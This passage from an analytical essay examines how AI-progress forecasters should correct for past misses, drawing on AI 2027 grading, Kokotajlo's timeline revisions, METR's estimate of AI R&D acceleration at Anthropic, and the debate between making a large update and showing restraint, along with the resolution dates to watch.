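Other records show forecasters expecting progress too soon. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI research is automated during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. Five had settled by September, and four of those were wrong because they expected too much too soon. One of the four was Elon Musk's prediction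 that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

A formula fitted to the superforecasters' record would make their next forecasts predict faster AI progress, and one fitted to the ledger would make its forecasters predict slower progress. Someone whose own forecasts are not in a record can't use the formula fitted to it.

### Correcting from one miss

Suppose a forecaster has given a 10% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at nearly everything before 2028. Because of Todd's FrontierMath miss, she decides to correct her own forecast by the same amount. On the log-odds scale, 32% is −0.75 and 94% is 2.75, so the miss is 3.5. Her 10% is −2.2, and adding 3.5 gives 1.3, or 79%.

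The correction is unsound because 32% and 94% are test scores. They don't show that events Todd considers 32% likely happen 94% of the time. Even if test scores could be used to correct probabilities, the answer would depend on which miss she had noticed.

| Miss | Size in log-odds | Her 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 32% to 94% | 3.5 | 79% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, 23% to 53% | 1.3 | 30% |
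| Work tasks done with AI help, 4% to 5.7% | 0.4 | 14% |

All three misses are in the same direction, but correcting the same forecast for each one gives results ranging from 14% to 79%. People remember the FrontierMath miss because it is the largest, and the largest miss on a list is usually partly due to luck. Applying the 3.5 correction to Todd's own forecast that 12% of work tasks would involve AI by 2027 gives 82%, which is hard to believe when the share was 5.7% at the end of 2025.

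### Why a long list of misses may be one miss

Averaging many misses doesn't solve this problem here, as it normally would, because these misses have a common cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to the old one. He often forecast about halfway between the two. The faster trend lasted, so those forecasts were all too low.

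If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, n errors contain about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, twenty misses are equivalent to about 1.2 independent misses, and adding more questions can't raise that number above 1.25. Croushore found the same weakness in the old evidence of bias in inflation forecasts, because nearly all of that evidence came from one inflationary episode.

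That one error is still informative because we now know that the faster trend lasted through 2025 and most of 2026, and any forecast that assumed otherwise should change. But a forecaster should use this fact only once. Todd says that he had stopped making the mistake by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards, so adding a correction for his 2025 record to a forecast he makes today would correct it twice. The only forecast he thinks may prove too high is $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue rate at the end of 2026.

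### What moved the dates

The AI Futures Project has published its changes of mind, so we can trace those of one forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo. The first four rows come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The milestones vary, so only the direction of each change is comparable.

| Date | Kokotajlo's forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 for an intelligence explosion | Later |
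| August 2025 | End of 2029 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Later |
| November 2025 | Around 2030 | Later |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Later |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 for AI that could replace a company's programmers | Earlier |
| August 2026 | Even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Earlier |

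AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced the April change, which brought the date for replacing programmers forward from late 2029. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed and they felt somewhat more confident in them.

Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

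Lifland and colleagues name new evidence as the main reason. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that its AI progress was about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

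They kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, compared the results with several simpler extrapolations, and looked for the fault in the model, without reaching a firm conclusion. They did not shift every date by the size of their past error, so this is closer to revising a theory than to recalibrating a forecaster. It also contradicts their own scored record, since AI 2027 had been too fast and correcting for that would have made the dates later.

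Other experts said in November that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027 (Croxton 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'*). A forecaster can admit an error, as in that title, and still base the new forecast entirely on new facts, so the admission doesn't show that they are correcting for past slowness.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of the revisions look like people "fixing their failure to update previously", because OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing this pace for months. If so, the forecasters were catching up with evidence they had discounted, rather than correcting a measured bias or learning much from METR.

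### The case for a large correction

A single surprise can justify a big change if it was much more likely under a rival view. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure of a model under which the speed-up had a 4% chance, and 10% sure of a faster model under which it had a 40% chance. If the speed-up is real, she should now put about 53% on the faster model, without needing any theory about her own bias.

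In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that AI is already speeding up AI research more than he had realised, and that it is also improving faster. Full automation is therefore closer than he thought, and progress towards it is quicker. Lifland and colleagues' simplest extrapolation still has the superhuman researcher arriving by the end of 2027, even though it assumes that AI causes no further acceleration.

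Forecasters who underestimated progress from 2022 to 2025 and again in 2025 and 2026 probably do tend to expect trends to fade. An intercept correction works well when a shift is permanent, and after two years, the faster trend looks more like a permanent shift than a temporary one such as a one-month strike.

Kokotajlo's revisions suggest that even attentive forecasters update too slowly. If revisions reflect all the available evidence, each should be about as likely to go later as earlier, whatever the direction of the previous one. His forecasts moved later four times in a row and then earlier three times. Seven coin tosses would switch between heads and tails no more than once only about 11% of the time. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with making several small revisions where one large one would have been enough.

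### The case for restraint

Most of the evidence behind the November revisions is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues' different methods are not independent confirmation, because several draw on METR's estimates or on Anthropic's reports about itself.

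The speed-up may also have other causes. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more computing power for experiments. He estimates that doubling the usual growth in that computing power would speed up progress 1.24 times with no extra help from AI. He also distrusts informal polls in which Anthropic staff said AI made their work up to 12 times faster, and prefers an OpenAI survey that implies about 1.3 times. That would speed up overall progress only about 1.1 times. Together, the two effects give a speed-up of about 1.4 times, which is inside METR's range but well below its central estimate, so his explanation is incomplete. He expects AI's true contribution to be somewhat larger.

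Another explanation doesn't involve AI research assistants. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same one-time boost a year later.

Even a correct estimate of the speed-up would apply only to AI research. Tadepalli argues that AI might automate that research and still lack the data to match experts in other fields. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths that benchmark trends predict AI can handle with those OpenAI and Google measured on real work inside their companies. The predictions were 33 and 41 times too long.

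Opinion has swung before. Greenblatt (2025) had seen good arguments for a very fast year, but in August 2025 he judged that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate "but not much faster" (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). Anyone who had fully corrected their forecast then would have had to reverse the correction within 15 months. Mowshowitz thinks the new forecasts are moving in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

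### The resolutions to watch

Some of Todd's forecasts resolve at the end of December 2026. He expects AI to complete six-hour tasks 80% of the time by then, and the leading companies to reach his figure of $225 billion. The results will test his judgment about trends, but they will provide little evidence about whether AI can take over research.

Anthropic's progress in the first half of 2027 should provide more evidence. The pace should keep rising if AI is speeding up its own development, but stay at the new, higher rate if nostalgebraist is right. More computing power could also keep raising the pace, so a continued rise would favour the large correction without proving it.

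The start of July 2027 is a clearer date. People at Anthropic had predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes treating that prediction as false if AI obviously cannot automate AI research, among other things, by the start of July. Its author expected the prediction to fail.

The main forecasts resolve at the end of 2027. Suppose the large correction implies a 50% chance that AI surpasses top experts by then and the restrained view implies 10%. If it happens, the odds shift by five to one towards the large correction. If it doesn't, they shift by only 1.8 to one towards restraint, which would leave much of the argument unresolved. Mowshowitz's next checkpoint would be the end of 2028, by which time he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman researcher existed.

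Even deciding what has happened may be hard. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, and a company may not release its strongest model. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes no deliberate slowdown, so a slowdown would leave it untested.
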